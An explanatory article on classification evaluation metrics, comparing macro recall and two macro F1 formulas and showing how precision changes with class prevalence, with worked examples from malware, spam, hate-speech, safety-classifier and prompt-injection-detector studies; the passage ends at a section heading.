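- **Monotonicity:** an additional correct label never lowers the score, and an additional error never raises it.
- **Class sensitivity:** the effect of a correct label or an error can depend on the classes involved.
- **Class decomposability:** the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
- **Prevalence invariance:** the score stays the same when the number of examples of any class changes, as long as the classifier's error rates within each true class stay the same.
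- **Chance correction:** the number of classes alone sets an upper limit, well below 1, on what a program can score by guessing without looking at the examples.

The table shows four scores. *Weighted F1* is the average of the class F1 scores, weighted by prevalence, so common classes count for more.

| Property | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
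| Class sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class decomposability | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prevalence invariance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chance correction | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Macro recall has all five properties, and macro F1 lacks only prevalence invariance. The two metrics also differ for programs that guess. With K classes, every guessing program has an expected macro recall of exactly 1/K and an expected macro F1 of at most 1/K, which it reaches by guessing each class as often as it occurs. A program that labels every message "routine" has a macro recall of 33.3% on both message test sets, but its macro F1 is 0.32 on the natural set and 0.17 on the balanced one.

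Macro F1 favours classifiers that predict each class about as often as it occurs in the test set, and a high score also requires good results on every class. Opitz suggests that this combination may explain the metric's popularity, and does not treat its dependence on the class mix as simply a fault. A developer who knows the class mix in deployment may want such a metric, while one who expects the mix to change has more reason to prefer macro recall.

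Weighted F1 and accuracy do worst on this list. On the natural message set, weighted F1 is 0.945, almost the same as the accuracy of 0.943, because routine messages supply 90% of the weight. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with classes of 800, 150 and 50 cases. Weighted F1 is 0.888 and accuracy is 0.890, but macro F1 is 0.707 because the smallest class has an F1 of 0.444.

Weighted F1 can even rise when a classifier makes another mistake. Suppose a test set has ten items in each of classes A, B and C. The classifier gets every A right but labels every B as C and every C as B, so weighted F1 is 0.333. Now add an eleventh A item, which the classifier labels B. F1 for class A falls from 1 to 0.952, but A also gets more weight because it has more items. Weighted F1 rises to 0.338, while accuracy falls from 33.3% to 32.3%.

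Any of these scores becomes prevalence-invariant if the evaluator first reweights the confusion matrix so that all classes have the same total, a step Opitz calls prevalence calibration. Accuracy then becomes macro recall, and weighted F1 becomes the macro F1 of a balanced set. The calibrated score is always calculated for equally frequent classes, though class frequencies in actual use may be very different.

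### Does macro F1 treat all classes equally?

Macro F1 gives each class's F1 the same weight, but the more common a class is, the more its errors affect the F1 of other classes. It is therefore misleading to say that macro F1 treats all classes equally, though many papers choose it on that basis. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of programs that classify software requirements, for example, concentrates on macro F1 for this reason when classes are unevenly distributed.

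Two possible improvements to the message classifier show the difference. The first would correct the 1% of routine messages that the classifier now labels as threats. The second would raise recall for threats from 30% to 60% by recognizing threats that it now labels "routine".

| Improvement | Gain in macro recall, either set | Gain in macro F1, natural set | Gain in macro F1, balanced set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
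| No routine messages labelled "threat" | 0.3 points | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| Recall for threats raised to 60% | 10 points | 0.068 | 0.127 |

The two improvements raise macro F1 by almost the same amount on the natural set, but on the balanced set the better recall raises it about 45 times as much as the removal of false alarms. A team that used macro F1 to choose between them could easily make a different choice after rebalancing its test set, even though each class has a weight of one third in both cases.

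Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the same objection for two classes. When the positive class is rare, a few errors on the majority class can change macro F1 drastically. They recommend macro recall for choosing programs that grade the output of language models.

Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, appear to find the opposite. In their simulation with two classes, macro F1 was robust to changes in prevalence. The reason lies in the simulated classifier, which gives the correct label with a fixed probability k and otherwise guesses according to the class mix of the test set. It therefore uses each label exactly as often as the class occurs, which makes precision equal to recall. For a class with prevalence p, both are k + (1 − k)p, and so is F1. The prevalences of the K classes add up to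 1, so

macro F1 = k + (1 − k)/K

The prevalences drop out of the result only because the classifier changes its guesses to suit each test set. With k at 50% and two classes, its recall for the positive class is 75% at 50% prevalence and 50.5% at 1%. The simulation does not show what happens when the same classifier is tested on a different mix of classes.

Lipton and colleagues give another reason to question whether macro F1 treats labels equally. Suppose one label applies to 50% of examples and another to 10%, and the classifier cannot recognize either. Labelling everything positive gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for a macro F1 of 0.42. Recognizing the common label perfectly would raise macro F1 to 0.59, while recognizing the rare one perfectly would raise it to about 0.83. They conclude that macro F1 in effect gives more weight to rare labels. Both labels still have equal weight in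 the average, but the rare label's F1 has more room to improve because it starts lower when everything is labelled positive.

### Two formulas called macro F1

The second formula that some papers call macro F1 makes comparisons harder still. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call the usual mean of the class F1 scores "averaged F1" and the other formula "F1 of averages":

F1 of averages = 2 × macro precision × macro recall ÷ (macro precision + macro recall)

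Every macro F1 given so far is the average of the per-class F1 scores. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) instead defines macro F1 as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, and states that it has no link to class size. That is incorrect, because precision depends on how many examples the other classes have. The paper's printed formula is also wrong. It divides by the sum of the reciprocals of macro precision and macro recall, which does not give the harmonic mean described in the text.

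The effect of rebalancing on the message classifier's macro F1 depends on the formula used. Averaged F1 barely changes, from 0.669 on the natural set to 0.667 on the balanced set, while the F1 of averages rises by 0.064, from 0.671 to 0.735.

The gap can be much larger. Opitz and Burst give an example with two classes, shown here with the true classes in the rows:

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Recall | Precision | F1 |
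|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |
| B | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 0.02 |

Only 200 of the 10,200 labels are correct, and the averaged F1 is 0.02. But macro precision and macro recall are both 50.5%, so the F1 of averages is 0.505. The very high precision for B offsets the very low precision for A in the average, and the reverse happens with recall. If the 10,000 errors were split evenly between the two classes, both formulas would give 0.02.

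Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than the averaged F1. The two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. For a real confusion matrix, the difference can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reaches it.

To find this limit, they treat the precision and recall of each class as numbers that can vary freely between 0 and 1. They show that the gap is largest when every class has either perfect precision and zero recall or the reverse. Every class then has an F1 of zero, and so does the average. If r of the K classes have perfect recall and the other s have perfect precision, macro recall is r/K and macro precision is s/K. Since r and s add up to K, the F1 of averages is 2rs/K². This is largest when the classes split as evenly as possible, which gives 0.5 for an even number of classes and slightly less for an odd number, such as 0.444 for three. No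 actual classifier can have perfect precision and zero recall for a class, but confusion matrices like the one above approach the limit as their errors increase.

The formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another example from the paper, making a classifier favour one class raises its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst also ran a program that guesses at random on 1,000 artificial data sets with a 95-to-5 class split. Its averaged F1 never went above about 0.41, while its F1 of averages reached about 0.56.

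They recommend the averaged F1 because it is much less sensitive to how errors divide between classes, and they ask researchers to say which formula they used. The ambiguity affected at least one competition, in 2023. Opitz quotes a team that had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers calculated macro F1 from average precision and average recall.

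## Can a balanced-set score predict performance on natural data?

Results from a balanced test set can predict performance on natural data if the examples within each class are alike in both, so that only the class proportions differ, and the developer knows the natural proportions. The calculation also needs the classifier's error rates for each class, so a single overall score is not enough.

In the message example, a "threat" label is right 94% of the time on the balanced set and 23% on the natural one. The classifier has 30% recall for threats and a 1% false positive rate on both sets, and these two rates are enough to calculate both figures.

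### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem converts recall, the probability of the label given the class, into precision, the probability of the class given the label.

With π, R and FPR as in the F1 formula, correctly labelled threats make up a share πR of all messages, and other messages wrongly labelled "threat" make up a share (1 − π)FPR, so

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)FPR)

On the natural set, πR is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0030 and (1 − π)FPR is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so precision is 0.0030 ÷ 0.0129, or 23%. On the balanced set, where prevalence is one third, the same calculation gives a precision of 0.1000 ÷ 0.1067, or 94%.

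The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds that a label is right = odds of the class × (R ÷ FPR)

The classifier is 30 times as likely to label a threat as "threat" as it is to give another message that label. The balanced set has one threat for every two other messages, so the odds that a "threat" label is right are 30 ÷ 2, or 15 to 1. The natural set has one threat for every 99 other messages, so the odds fall to 30 ÷ 99, or about 0.3 to 1.

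With only two classes, the odds form can also convert a published precision when the paper gives no false positive rate. The reader multiplies the precision's odds by the new class odds and divides by the old class odds. *Improved pathogenicity prediction for rare human missense variants*, a study of programs that predict which genetic variants cause disease, uses an equivalent formula to calculate the precision each test set would have given at 50% prevalence. This avoided discarding examples to balance every set, which would have wasted test data.

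### Reweighting the confusion matrix

The formula for precision treats everything outside the class as one group. With three or more classes, its result can be wrong, because the false positive rate is an average over the other classes and may change with their proportions. The formula works for the "threat" label only because the classifier gives that label to 1% of routine messages and also to 1% of complaints.

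The false positive rate for the "complaint" label differs between the two sets. The classifier gives this label to 3% of routine messages but 20% of threats, and threats make up a larger share of the balanced set, so the rate is 11.5% there and 3.2% on the natural set. With a rate of 11.5% and a prevalence of 9%, the formula predicts a precision of 42% for complaints, but precision on the natural set is 72%.

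Reweighting the whole confusion matrix gives the right answer for every class. It takes three steps:

1. Divide each class's natural prevalence by its prevalence in the balanced set. The resulting weights are 0.90 ÷ 0.333 = 2.7 for routine messages, 0.27 for complaints and 0.03 for threats.
2. Multiply every cell in a class's row by its weight.
3. Calculate the scores from the new table in the usual way.

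**Balanced test set, reweighted to natural proportions**

| True class | Weight | Labelled routine | Labelled complaint | Labelled threat | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 2.70 | 2,592.0 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 2,700 |
| Complaint | 0.27 | 40.5 | 226.8 | 2.7 | 270 |
| Threat | 0.03 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 30 |
| Total | | 2,647.5 | 313.8 | 38.7 | 3,000 |

Precision for threats is now 9.0 ÷ 38.7, or 23%, and precision for complaints is 226.8 ÷ 313.8, or 72%. Accuracy is 94.26% and macro F1 is 0.669, the same as on the natural set. Every cell is exactly 0.3 times the corresponding cell of the natural table, because this set has 3,000 messages and the natural set has 10,000.

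With real data the match would be less exact, partly because the reweighted precision depends heavily on a few routine messages. Each routine message counts 90 times as much as a threat. On the balanced set, the classifier labelled 10 of the 1,000 routine messages as threats. If it had happened to mislabel 13, the predicted precision would have been 19% instead of 23%.

### How precision falls as a class becomes rarer

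Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale so that very rare classes remain visible. Their example is a hypothetical classifier with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows points on this classifier's curve and the number of alarms the classifier would raise in a million examples.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
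|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 300,000 | 500 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 60,000 | 900 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 990 | 85.8% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 37.5% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms only double, but correct alarms fall to one five-thousandth of their original number. A false positive rate of 0.1% is negligible on a balanced set, but not when positives are this rare. Computer security researchers use the term *base-rate fallacy* for judging a detector by such rates without considering how rare attacks are.

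*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, applies the formula to a real filter built on the language model BERT. On a balanced test set, the filter had 98.66% recall and a false positive rate of 0.82%, which gave a precision of 99.18%. If both rates stay the same, the calculated precision is 96.76% when 20% of messages are spam, 93.03% at 10% and 86.36% at 5%. Accuracy would hardly change, going from 98.9% on the balanced set to about 99.2% at 5% spam.

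Two commercial filters tested in the same study show why one balanced score cannot predict precision. Plino caught 91.37% of spam but also flagged 31.14% of legitimate messages. OOPspam caught 64.21% of spam and flagged 0.25% of legitimate messages. Their macro recalls are close, at 80.1% and 82.0%, but if 5% of messages were spam, the formula would give a precision of about 13% for Plino and 93% for OOPspam.

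Even a very good detector can have low precision when the class it detects is rarer. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) evaluated detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Their best detector had an F1 of nearly 0.99 on the ordinary test set, where it caught at least 95.8% of every type of attack and flagged 1.3% of harmless inputs. If we assume an overall recall of 98%, its precision would be about 89% if one input in ten were an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

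Precision starts to fall much earlier for weak detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, only 4.0% of the references that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged would be invented. By the odds formula, GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a real one. Its precision would still be about 67% on a set with equal numbers of both.

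With two classes, a classifier that has higher precision than another on a balanced set will also have higher precision on natural data, whatever the prevalence. *HALLMARK* notes that the ratio of recall to false positive rate decides which tool has the higher precision, and this ratio does not depend on prevalence. Rankings by F1 or accuracy, however, can reverse when prevalence changes.

All these calculations need an estimate of the natural prevalence, which is often uncertain. The spam study cites one collection of text messages with 13.4% spam and a more recent estimate of 35% for messages sent worldwide. For invented references, *HALLMARK* found only counts of affected papers, such as 53 of 4,841 at one conference, but the formula needs the share of individual references that are invented.

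It is reasonable to publish results for a range of prevalences. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* does this for a medical test, recalculating precision and F1 for positive rates from 5% to 15%. It also warns that the calculation does not replace testing on patients from places with different positive rates.

### The TESSERACT experiments on Android malware

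Malware detectors have had very high published scores, partly because researchers tested them on collections with an unrealistic share of malware. MaMaDroid, for example, had a reported F1 of up to 0.99 on a set in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) called this problem *spatial bias* in *TESSERACT* and measured its effect using 129,728 Android apps. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in an extended version of the paper, also titled *TESSERACT*.

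The larger collection included 26,387 malware apps, about 10% of the total. The researchers labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three.

They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the four following years. To raise the share of malware in the test set, they kept all the malware and removed harmless apps at random. Going from 10% to 90% malware this way leaves only about one harmless app in 81. Recall for malware stays the same, but most false alarms disappear, so precision and F1 rise. Adding malware instead would have had the same effect on precision but needed too much computing power and storage.

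Kan and colleagues also varied the share of malware in the training set. They tested two detectors. Drebin adds up weighted features of an app, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features.

**F1 for malware, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2018**

| Detector | Malware in training set | Test set with 10% malware | Test set with 90% malware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
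| Drebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.84 |

For Drebin, the better training mix depends on the test mix. Training with 10% malware gives a higher F1 on the realistic test set, while training with 90% malware gives a much higher F1 on the unrealistic one. For DeepDrebin, training with 90% malware gives a higher F1 on both test sets, by 0.03 on the realistic set and 0.45 on the unrealistic one.

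The F1 formula makes it possible to estimate the error rates behind these scores. Each version of Drebin has two F1 scores, and the only unknowns are its recall and its false positive rate. Treating each score as the result for one pooled test set and solving the two equations gives these approximate figures:

| Drebin trained with | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 10% malware | Precision at 90% malware |
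|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% malware | 36% | 2% | 67% | 99% |
| 90% malware | 68% | 20% | 27% | 97% |

Training Drebin on more malware makes it much more likely to label an app malicious. The extra false alarms barely affect its score when only a tenth of the test apps are harmless, but they outnumber the additional malware it catches when nine tenths are harmless.

With these rates, the two versions of Drebin would have the same F1 at about 16% malware. Kan and colleagues cite estimates of the real share that range from about 6%, based on a company's own data, to 16.3%, based on an analysis of a large app archive. They chose 10% and warned other researchers not to treat it as universal. At 10%, the version trained with less malware has the higher F1, but at the top of the range the two would be about equal.

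### Must the test mix match the real one?

Kan and colleagues set three requirements for a fair test, one of which is that the share of malware in the test set be as close as possible to its estimated share in actual use. They let developers choose any mix for training. Pendlebury and colleagues had already argued that the test mix must be realistic, and suggested removing examples of the larger class where a data set had the wrong proportions.

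Brabec and colleagues reject this advice and name the original TESSERACT paper as an example of it. They agree that precision measured on the wrong mix misleads readers. But the formula gives precision for any prevalence, so the test set does not need the natural mix. They argue that it should contain enough examples of both classes to measure recall and the false positive rate accurately. Removing examples to match a ratio makes those measurements less accurate.

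They tested the argument on ImageNet's validation photographs, using a standard image network to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard. They wanted to estimate precision at a prevalence of one in 100, but only one photograph in 1,000 shows an agama. For one estimate, they kept all 50,000 photographs and adjusted precision with the formula. For the other, they kept the 50 agamas and 4,950 randomly selected photographs of other things.

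Brabec and colleagues repeated the random selection 30 times and plotted precision against recall for each sample. The network and the agamas were the same every time, but the curves varied considerably because there were so few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full set would contain about 50 false alarms and a reduced set only about 5, so a difference of two or three would change the estimated precision noticeably.

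Discarding examples does even more damage when the original set is balanced, because the discarded examples come from the rare classes. To give the balanced message set natural proportions, a developer could keep all 1,000 routine messages but only 100 complaints and 11 threats. The estimate of recall for threats would then rest on 11 messages instead of 1,000.

TESSERACT's rule depends on each field having a typical class mix that researchers can estimate. The rule protects readers who take a printed F1 as a forecast. Brabec and colleagues allow for cases with no single natural mix, such as a program that detects a disease both in regions where it is common and in regions where it is rare. Their method assumes that the kinds of examples within each class stay the same when the mix changes.

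If that last assumption holds, Brabec and colleagues have the better argument. Random removal changes only the proportions, so on average it gives the same precision as the formula, but with more error. TESSERACT's explanation of its results relies on the same fact, that recall stays constant while false alarms fall in proportion to the number of harmless apps. Researchers who use the formula should still report the result for a realistic mix, since many readers will look only at the headline score.

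The objection applies to discarding data, not to collecting a natural sample. A natural sample also contains many examples of the common class, which the formula needs. *Species-specific microRNA discovery and target prediction in the soybean cyst nematode*, a study of programs that search worm DNA for a kind of gene, shows how having too few can make precision look better than it is. It adjusted precision to a realistic ratio of 1,000 false candidates per true one. At the strictest threshold in one experiment, the adjusted precision was 100%, which implies that the program made no false positive errors in the test. An observed false positive rate of zero stays zero at any ratio, even if the true rate is high enough for false positives to far outnumber correct results.

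Neither method can correct for differences in the kind of examples the two test sets contain. In Kan and colleagues' tests, Drebin's F1 was 0.85 when the training and test sets both mixed apps from all five years, but 0.47 when the test apps were newer than the training apps. Both tests had 10% malware, so reweighting could not have predicted the drop.

### Content-safety classifiers on real traffic

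Hate speech is rare enough to make these effects extreme. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. No detector they tested had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech, but only with very low precision.

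The best conventional detectors scored about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of all tweets. Flagging everything in that group would give 50% recall and a false positive rate of about 3.1%. Precision would be about 5% at 0.29% prevalence, but about 94% on a test set with equal numbers of hateful and other tweets from the same sample. These figures are approximate because they combine averages across eight languages.

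The formula can also be turned around to find the false positive rate that a detector would need:

highest acceptable FPR = R × π ÷ (1 − π) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

A detector that catches 80% of hateful tweets with 80% precision can wrongly flag at most about 6 in every 10,000 other tweets. An ordinary balanced test set would be too small to show whether a detector meets that standard. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the detectors were unsuited to removing tweets automatically but useful for choosing which ones human moderators should read first.

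*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes safety classifiers that check Polish prompts to AI systems for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The smaller of the two final models had a precision of 98.5% on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 toxic prompts, and 77.65% on prompts from real users. The two sets differed in the kinds of prompts they contained as well as in class mix, so class mix may not explain the whole drop.

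The comparison between Bielik Guard and HerBERT-PL-Guard on the user prompts is easier to interpret, since both were tested on the same prompts. Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65% and a false positive rate of 0.63%, compared with 31.55% and 4.70% for HerBERT-PL-Guard. These figures imply that, for every 1,000 harmless prompts in the data, both models correctly flagged about 22 harmful ones, but Bielik Guard raised about 6 false alarms and HerBERT-PL-Guard about 47. On a balanced set, the difference in precision would look minor. If both models caught 80% of harmful prompts, for example, and their false positive rates stayed the same, precision would be about 99% for Bielik Guard and 94% for HerBERT-PL-Guard.

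Results from Gadzi Język could not have predicted either figure, because about 97% of the benchmark's prompts concern crime and almost none are harmless. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, discovered this problem when they used the benchmark to set the thresholds of another Polish safety classifier, which then flagged every safe text as crime. A program that gave every prompt only the label "crime" would have scored 0.910 on micro-averaged F1 on the benchmark.

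Reweighting cannot fix a benchmark that has no harmless examples to give more weight to. Górski and colleagues instead chose new thresholds using a more balanced collection of 4,522 texts, 1,741 of them safe. This made the classifier usable on ordinary text, but it caught fewer of the toxic prompts in Gadzi Język.

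## What else changes when a test set is balanced?

Reweighting corrects the class proportions of a test set, but not the choice of examples within each class. Gadzi Język, the benchmark of toxic Polish prompts, is an obvious case because it has almost no harmless prompts to reweight. The problem is harder to see in most balanced sets because they have plenty of examples of every class. People often searched for, selected or wrote those examples, which can make them easier or harder to classify than the data the classifier processes in use.

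### The same-examples assumption

Reweighting assumes that the examples within each class come from the same distribution in both sets, so only the class proportions differ. Researchers call such a difference *label shift* or *prior probability shift*. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) explains that a fixed classifier's label depends only on the example, so if two test sets draw their threats from the same distribution, the classifier labels the same share of them "threat" in each, apart from chance.

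A confusion matrix cannot show whether the assumption is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the assumption, which it uses for a mathematical result, as "not an empirical claim".

The assumption is most plausible when the class produces the features. Flu causes fever, for example, so an outbreak can multiply the number of flu patients without much changing their symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as a case where the assumption makes no sense. Today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, so if rain becomes more common, the conditions have changed too. In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) accept that changing class proportions can invalidate predictions based on fixed error rates, but argue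 that this mainly affects one of two general types of problem.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

The earliest clear statement of the problem comes from medicine. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of studies to find out why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after initial optimism about them. They concluded that a test can look better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. Doctors now call this *spectrum bias*.

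*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in patients with symptoms such as a sore throat, about 10% of whom are infected. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. It found 97% recall and a 3% false positive rate, which would give 78% precision at 10% prevalence. Another study tested the general population, where prevalence was also 10%, and found 72% recall and an 8% false positive rate, which give only 50% precision.

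The calculation from the hospital study used the right prevalence but the wrong error rates. The study's infected patients were probably easy to tell apart from people with orthopaedic problems, while a family doctor sees many cases in between.

Usher-Smith and colleagues took the error rates from simulations in which people have a disease if some quantity, such as their blood glucose, reaches a threshold. The test measures that quantity imperfectly, so it makes most of its mistakes on people close to the threshold. With 20% of people ill, the test had 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate when the values formed a single bell curve. When the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, recall was 98% and the false positive rate was 1%. Precision would be 81% in the first population and 96% in the second, even though prevalence is the same.

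The single-curve simulation also shows how a change in prevalence can change recall. If average glucose falls, fewer people have diabetes, and a larger share of those who do are only just above the threshold, so recall falls too.

The error rates of real tests can also vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between the two. In the pooled results, the false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. The choice of patients can have a much larger effect. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which a measure of diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies.

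### Five ways to balance a test set

Whether reweighting works depends on how the developers balanced the set:

| Method | Rare-class examples | Common-class examples | Can reweighting recover natural results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing common examples at random | All kept | Random sample | Yes |
| Duplicating rare examples | Same examples, repeated | All kept | Yes, but the copies add no information |
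| Searching by keyword | Only those with the keywords | Usually only those with the keywords | No |
| Choosing near-misses | Often all kept | Only those that resemble the rare class | No |
| Writing examples to order | Written for the test | Written for the test | No |

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested random removal on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a leg vein. A blood test was positive for 271 of the 289 patients who had a clot and for 621 of the 1,006 who did not, so its precision was 30%. The researchers then kept all 289 patients with clots and randomly picked 289 of the others, repeating the selection 100 times. In a typical balanced sample, 178 of the patients without clots tested positive, which would give a precision of 60%. Counting each patient without a clot 3.48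 times (1,006 ÷ 289) brought the precision back to 30%.

This worked because both groups came from the same 1,295 patients. If the researchers had recruited the comparison group separately, its members might never have had symptoms of a clot. It would also be unclear how many people each member represented, so there would be no correct weight.

Copying every rare example the same number of times also leaves the distribution within the class unchanged. But ten threats copied 100 times each are still ten distinct threats, and if the classifier misses one, it misses all 100 copies. Creating artificial examples by blending real ones does change the distribution.

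Keyword search changes it much more. Suppose 70% of threats contain an obvious word such as "kill", and the classifier catches 42% of these but only 2% of the rest, which are veiled. Its overall recall is 30%, as in the earlier tables. If the threats in a test set were found by searching for such words, measured recall would be 42%. The search would also find harmless messages such as "this queue is killing me". If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of those, compared with 1% of all other harmless messages, the precision calculated from this test set for 1% prevalence would be about 4%, when the true figure is 23%.

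Hate speech researchers have often used keyword search because random samples contain so little hate. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that less than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. In one well-known data set the share is 31%, but a single user wrote 96% of its racist tweets and another wrote 44% of its sexist ones. A detector could do well on that set partly by recognizing those two users' writing styles.

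Rahman and colleagues searched more broadly. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older data sets, applied them to a large random collection of tweets, and kept every tweet that any of them scored above a threshold. People then labelled a random sample of these. In the final set of 4,999 tweets, 14.1% were hateful, and several existing detectors performed much worse on it. The set is still not a natural sample, because it leaves out any hateful tweet that all the classifiers scored below the threshold.

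### Question pairs that never appeared in the balanced set

Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) found in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* that a classifier can do well on a demanding test with many near-misses and still do poorly on ordinary examples. They used Quora Question Pairs, a data set for training programs to recognize when two questions on the website Quora have the same meaning. Many of its non-matching pairs are near-misses, which its creators chose because the questions were on similar topics.

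To find duplicates, a website has to compare each new question with all the old ones, and almost none of them match. Mussmann and colleagues therefore built another test set from every possible pair of test questions. Of its 8.5 billion pairs, 43,413 were matches, or about 1 in 190,000.

They scored the models on this set by *average precision*, which measures how well a classifier ranks examples and needs no threshold. To calculate it, sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest. At each true positive, note the precision among all examples up to that point, then average these values over all the true positives. If a set has three threats and they come 1st, 3rd and 10th in the ranking, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and average precision is about 0.66. In general,

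average precision = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall × precision at that threshold)

A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence. For all the question pairs, that is 0.0005%.

Mussmann and colleagues trained four language models on the original, roughly balanced kind of data and tested them on both sets:

| Model | Accuracy, balanced set | F1, balanced set | Precision at 20% recall, all pairs | Average precision, all pairs |
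|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 82.5% | 77.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| XLNet | 83.0% | 77.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa | 84.4% | 80.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| ALBERT | 79.6% | 73.0% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

RoBERTa scores best on the balanced set, but even at a threshold so strict that the model misses 80% of the matches, only one in 40 pairs it flags is a match.

Low prevalence accounts for much of this. At 2.5% precision and 20% recall, RoBERTa produces about 340,000 false alarms, or only one for every 25,000 non-matching pairs. Its average precision is about 4,000 times that of a random ranking. The 84.4% and 2.0% figures are also different measures, so the drop between them doesn't by itself show whether the new pairs were harder.

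The false alarms are better evidence that the kind of example mattered. One model confidently matched a question about overcoming seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty, and a question about life in the year 10,000 with one about new banknotes and illegal money in India. A person would reject these pairs at once, but the original data had few like them, so the models had not learned to reject them and the balanced test could not reveal the problem. Reweighting could not reveal it either, because it cannot add a type of example that is missing from the test set.

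Another experiment changed the training data but kept the test set the same, so test-set prevalence cannot explain the difference in results. BERT's average precision rose from 2.4% to 16.4% when the researchers trained it on a random selection of matches and non-matches from all possible pairs. This training set had fewer matches than the original, so the gain probably came from the different non-matches.

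#### Labels for 8.5 billion pairs

Nobody could label that many pairs by hand, so Mussmann and colleagues inferred most of the labels. If people had marked question A as matching B and B as matching C, they counted A and C as a match too. They treated every other pair as a non-match, but some of those pairs must be unlabelled matches. When a model correctly identifies one, it counts as a false positive.

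The best run on their development data had 8.2% precision at 20% recall. To see how much bad labels affected this result, they read 100 of the run's apparent false alarms, half from pairs with similar wording and half from the remaining pairs. The model was wrong in 72% of the similar pairs and 92% of the others. Correcting for the bad labels raised the estimated precision to only 9.5%.

The correction was much larger for better models. A BERT model with a different design, trained on pairs for which earlier versions gave uncertain predictions, had 55.1% precision with the inferred labels and an estimated 79.3% after the manual check. As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes are matches that the original labellers never saw.

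The four models in the table date from 2018 and 2019, and current models would probably do better. But a newer model's score on the balanced set still wouldn't measure how well the model handles unrelated pairs.

The researchers' method includes rare kinds of mistakes without scoring every pair. They scored all 12.8 million non-matching pairs with similar wording, where they expected most errors. They also scored a random sample of the rest, weighted to represent the billions they left out. A test set can therefore include deliberately chosen near-misses and still estimate performance on natural data, as long as it also samples the easier examples and the weights are known.

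### HateDay

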